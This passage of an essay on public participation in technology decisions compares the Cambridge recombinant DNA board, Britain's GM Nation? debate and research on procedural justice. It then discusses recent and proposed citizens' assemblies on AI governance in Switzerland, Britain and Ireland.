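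Scheffler's history also shows that people who accept one use of a technology may not accept the next. When Biogen applied in 1980, a former member of the review board, who had approved only university research, told the city that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of a recombinant DNA factory. By the same logic, people who agree to let a company test an AI agent in a sealed computer haven't agreed to let the agent run a power station.

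The reconvened board did learn, however, that many buildings near Biogen's site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. Collins and Evans would include this kind of local knowledge in a technical discussion, and the molecular biologists at Asilomar had no reason to think of it.

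### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

In 2003 the British government held a much larger public debate on whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) explain in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* that the government promised to consider the public's views as well as its expert advisers'. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the official aim of informing the decision with views from "the grass roots level".

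An independent board ran the debate. The board began with discussion workshops, mostly for people who weren't active on the issue, to find out which questions mattered to them. That summer anyone could attend one of several hundred meetings or fill in a questionnaire. The organisers knew these would attract people with strong opinions, so they also recruited ten small groups from the general public. The Open University explains that each group met at the beginning and end of the consultation, as a check on whether the people at the open meetings were typical.

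*Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared more than 36,000 questionnaires with a representative survey and found that the wider public was more ambivalent about GM crops than the people who had chosen to take part in Britain's public debate on them. The official evaluators, several of whom also worked on that comparison, concluded that the debate had overstated how strongly Britons opposed GM, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

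A House of Commons committee was also disappointed. In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), it called the exercise an opportunity missed and blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight" deadline. The government's reviews of the science and economics and the results of its farm trials came out too late to inform the debate.

In March 2004 ministers said there was no scientific case for banning all GM crops and they would judge each one separately. They approved a type of maize with conditions but rejected beet and oilseed rape because farm trials had shown that growing them harmed wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, soon abandoned its plans for Britain and blamed the conditions. Opponents of GM therefore got most of what they wanted, but mainly because of the trial results and Bayer's commercial decision. Public hostility may have influenced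 both the government and Bayer, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the debate.

Ministers received a record of how thousands of participants felt, which they could discount because the participants were unrepresentative. Nobody had asked the participants to question witnesses or agree on a recommendation. In Cambridge, by contrast, the council received eight specific proposals from people who had spent months studying the evidence.

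### Whether people accept decisions they dislike

The council's decision disappointed Wald, but he still respected the board. Psychologists have found this pattern in experiments too. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the targets, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. This uncomfortable result suggests that an organisation can gain goodwill from a consultation it intends to ignore.

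Political scientists are more sceptical that participation makes government decisions more acceptable. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) conclude that governments can do little to make people accept a policy by improving how they decide on it. Whether people like the outcome matters much more. Arnesen (2017) reports a similar result from two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*. Participants found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, and having influence over it made no comparable difference.

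If this is right, Meselson's praise for the Cambridge board is weak evidence, because the board let his colleagues continue their research. Wald's praise is better evidence, but he was only one professor.

The outcome's large effect on acceptance can also be misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 residents get the decision they wanted, and 80% of them accept it, compared with 30% of the others. A fairer procedure then raises acceptance among the losers to 40%. The outcome makes a difference of 50 percentage points and the procedure only 10. But any decision will disappoint somebody, and an honest adviser can't change her findings to please them, though she can improve the procedure. Werner and Marien make a similar argument in *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022), and in their experiments participation made decisions seem fairer to losers as well as winners.

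Most people never take part in a consultation and at best hear about it on the news. For *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Lefevere surveyed 3,102 Belgians about decisions that politicians had made either alone or after consulting a panel of citizens. Compared with politicians deciding alone, consulting a panel raised political support among these non-participants if the government fully adopted the panel's recommendations and lowered it if the government didn't.

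This seems to contradict the experiment with students, in which even useless consultation helped, but the students had spoken for themselves and may have valued being heard. Someone who only reads that a panel met can judge it only by its results. For a body like the UN AI panel, whose audience is nearly everyone, the Belgian result is probably the better guide, although the study tested trust in politics, not in expert advisers.

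### Citizens' deliberation on AI

In November 2025 two Swiss universities held a citizens' assembly on AI for the country's French-speaking region. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from the 40 participants along with a survey of 734 residents. The survey helps to avoid one of the problems with GM Nation?, because readers can compare the assembly's views with those of a larger group. But universities can't commit a government to anything, and ministers don't have to read the proposals.

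In 2023, the People's Panel on AI, a small group of randomly chosen people, followed the public events held around the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. They asked for AI to be governed by a global body that would include citizens as well as scientists and companies. The governments at the summit hadn't asked for their advice and didn't have to reply. When the UN created its AI panel two years later, it gave ordinary citizens no comparable role.

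Much of the demand for citizens' assemblies on AI comes from specialists and politicians. In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh held an assembly of stakeholders, including some of its own AI researchers, which led to the report *Governing the Future* (University of Edinburgh, *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*). The report recommends a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen at random to reflect the population (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

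An Irish parliamentary committee also wants a citizens' assembly on AI. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* lists the idea among the 85 recommendations in the committee's first report on AI. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, was still urging the government to act in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Irish assembly could be the most informative test so far, because Ireland has a tradition of responding to citizens' assemblies. When its parliament set up the assembly that considered abortion, in 2016, it required the government to respond to every recommendation. A referendum on abortion followed in 2018.

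### What makes a consultation count

When the Cambridge board met, Harvard and MIT couldn't start their P3 experiments until the city council made its decision, so their scientists had a strong reason to explain themselves to the board's members, who included a nurse and a nun. They had no such reason when Harvard advertised its meeting in the classified pages. An AI company likewise has little reason to send its best engineers to a university's assembly if it can release its model whatever the assembly concludes.

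A government also has to be careful what it promises. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their work into account. A promise to give a reasoned response to each proposal would have been easier to keep.

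A government that consults the public about AI could also divide the work as Collins and Evans suggest. Suppose British ministers want to decide how much help with cyberattacks a model may give before its developer has to restrict it. A randomly chosen assembly could hear from AISI, the developers and their critics, and then recommend a limit. This would mean judging how much risk to accept, which needs no special training. AISI would then test whether each model stays within the limit. But the limit would have little effect without a law to enforce it.

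The UN AI panel could offer to answer citizens' questions, but not to carry out their recommendations, because its mandate rules out prescribing policy. If an assembly in Ireland asked why the panel believes safeguards can't keep pace with AI, the panel could print the question and a reply in its next annual report, and say whether the question had changed its view.
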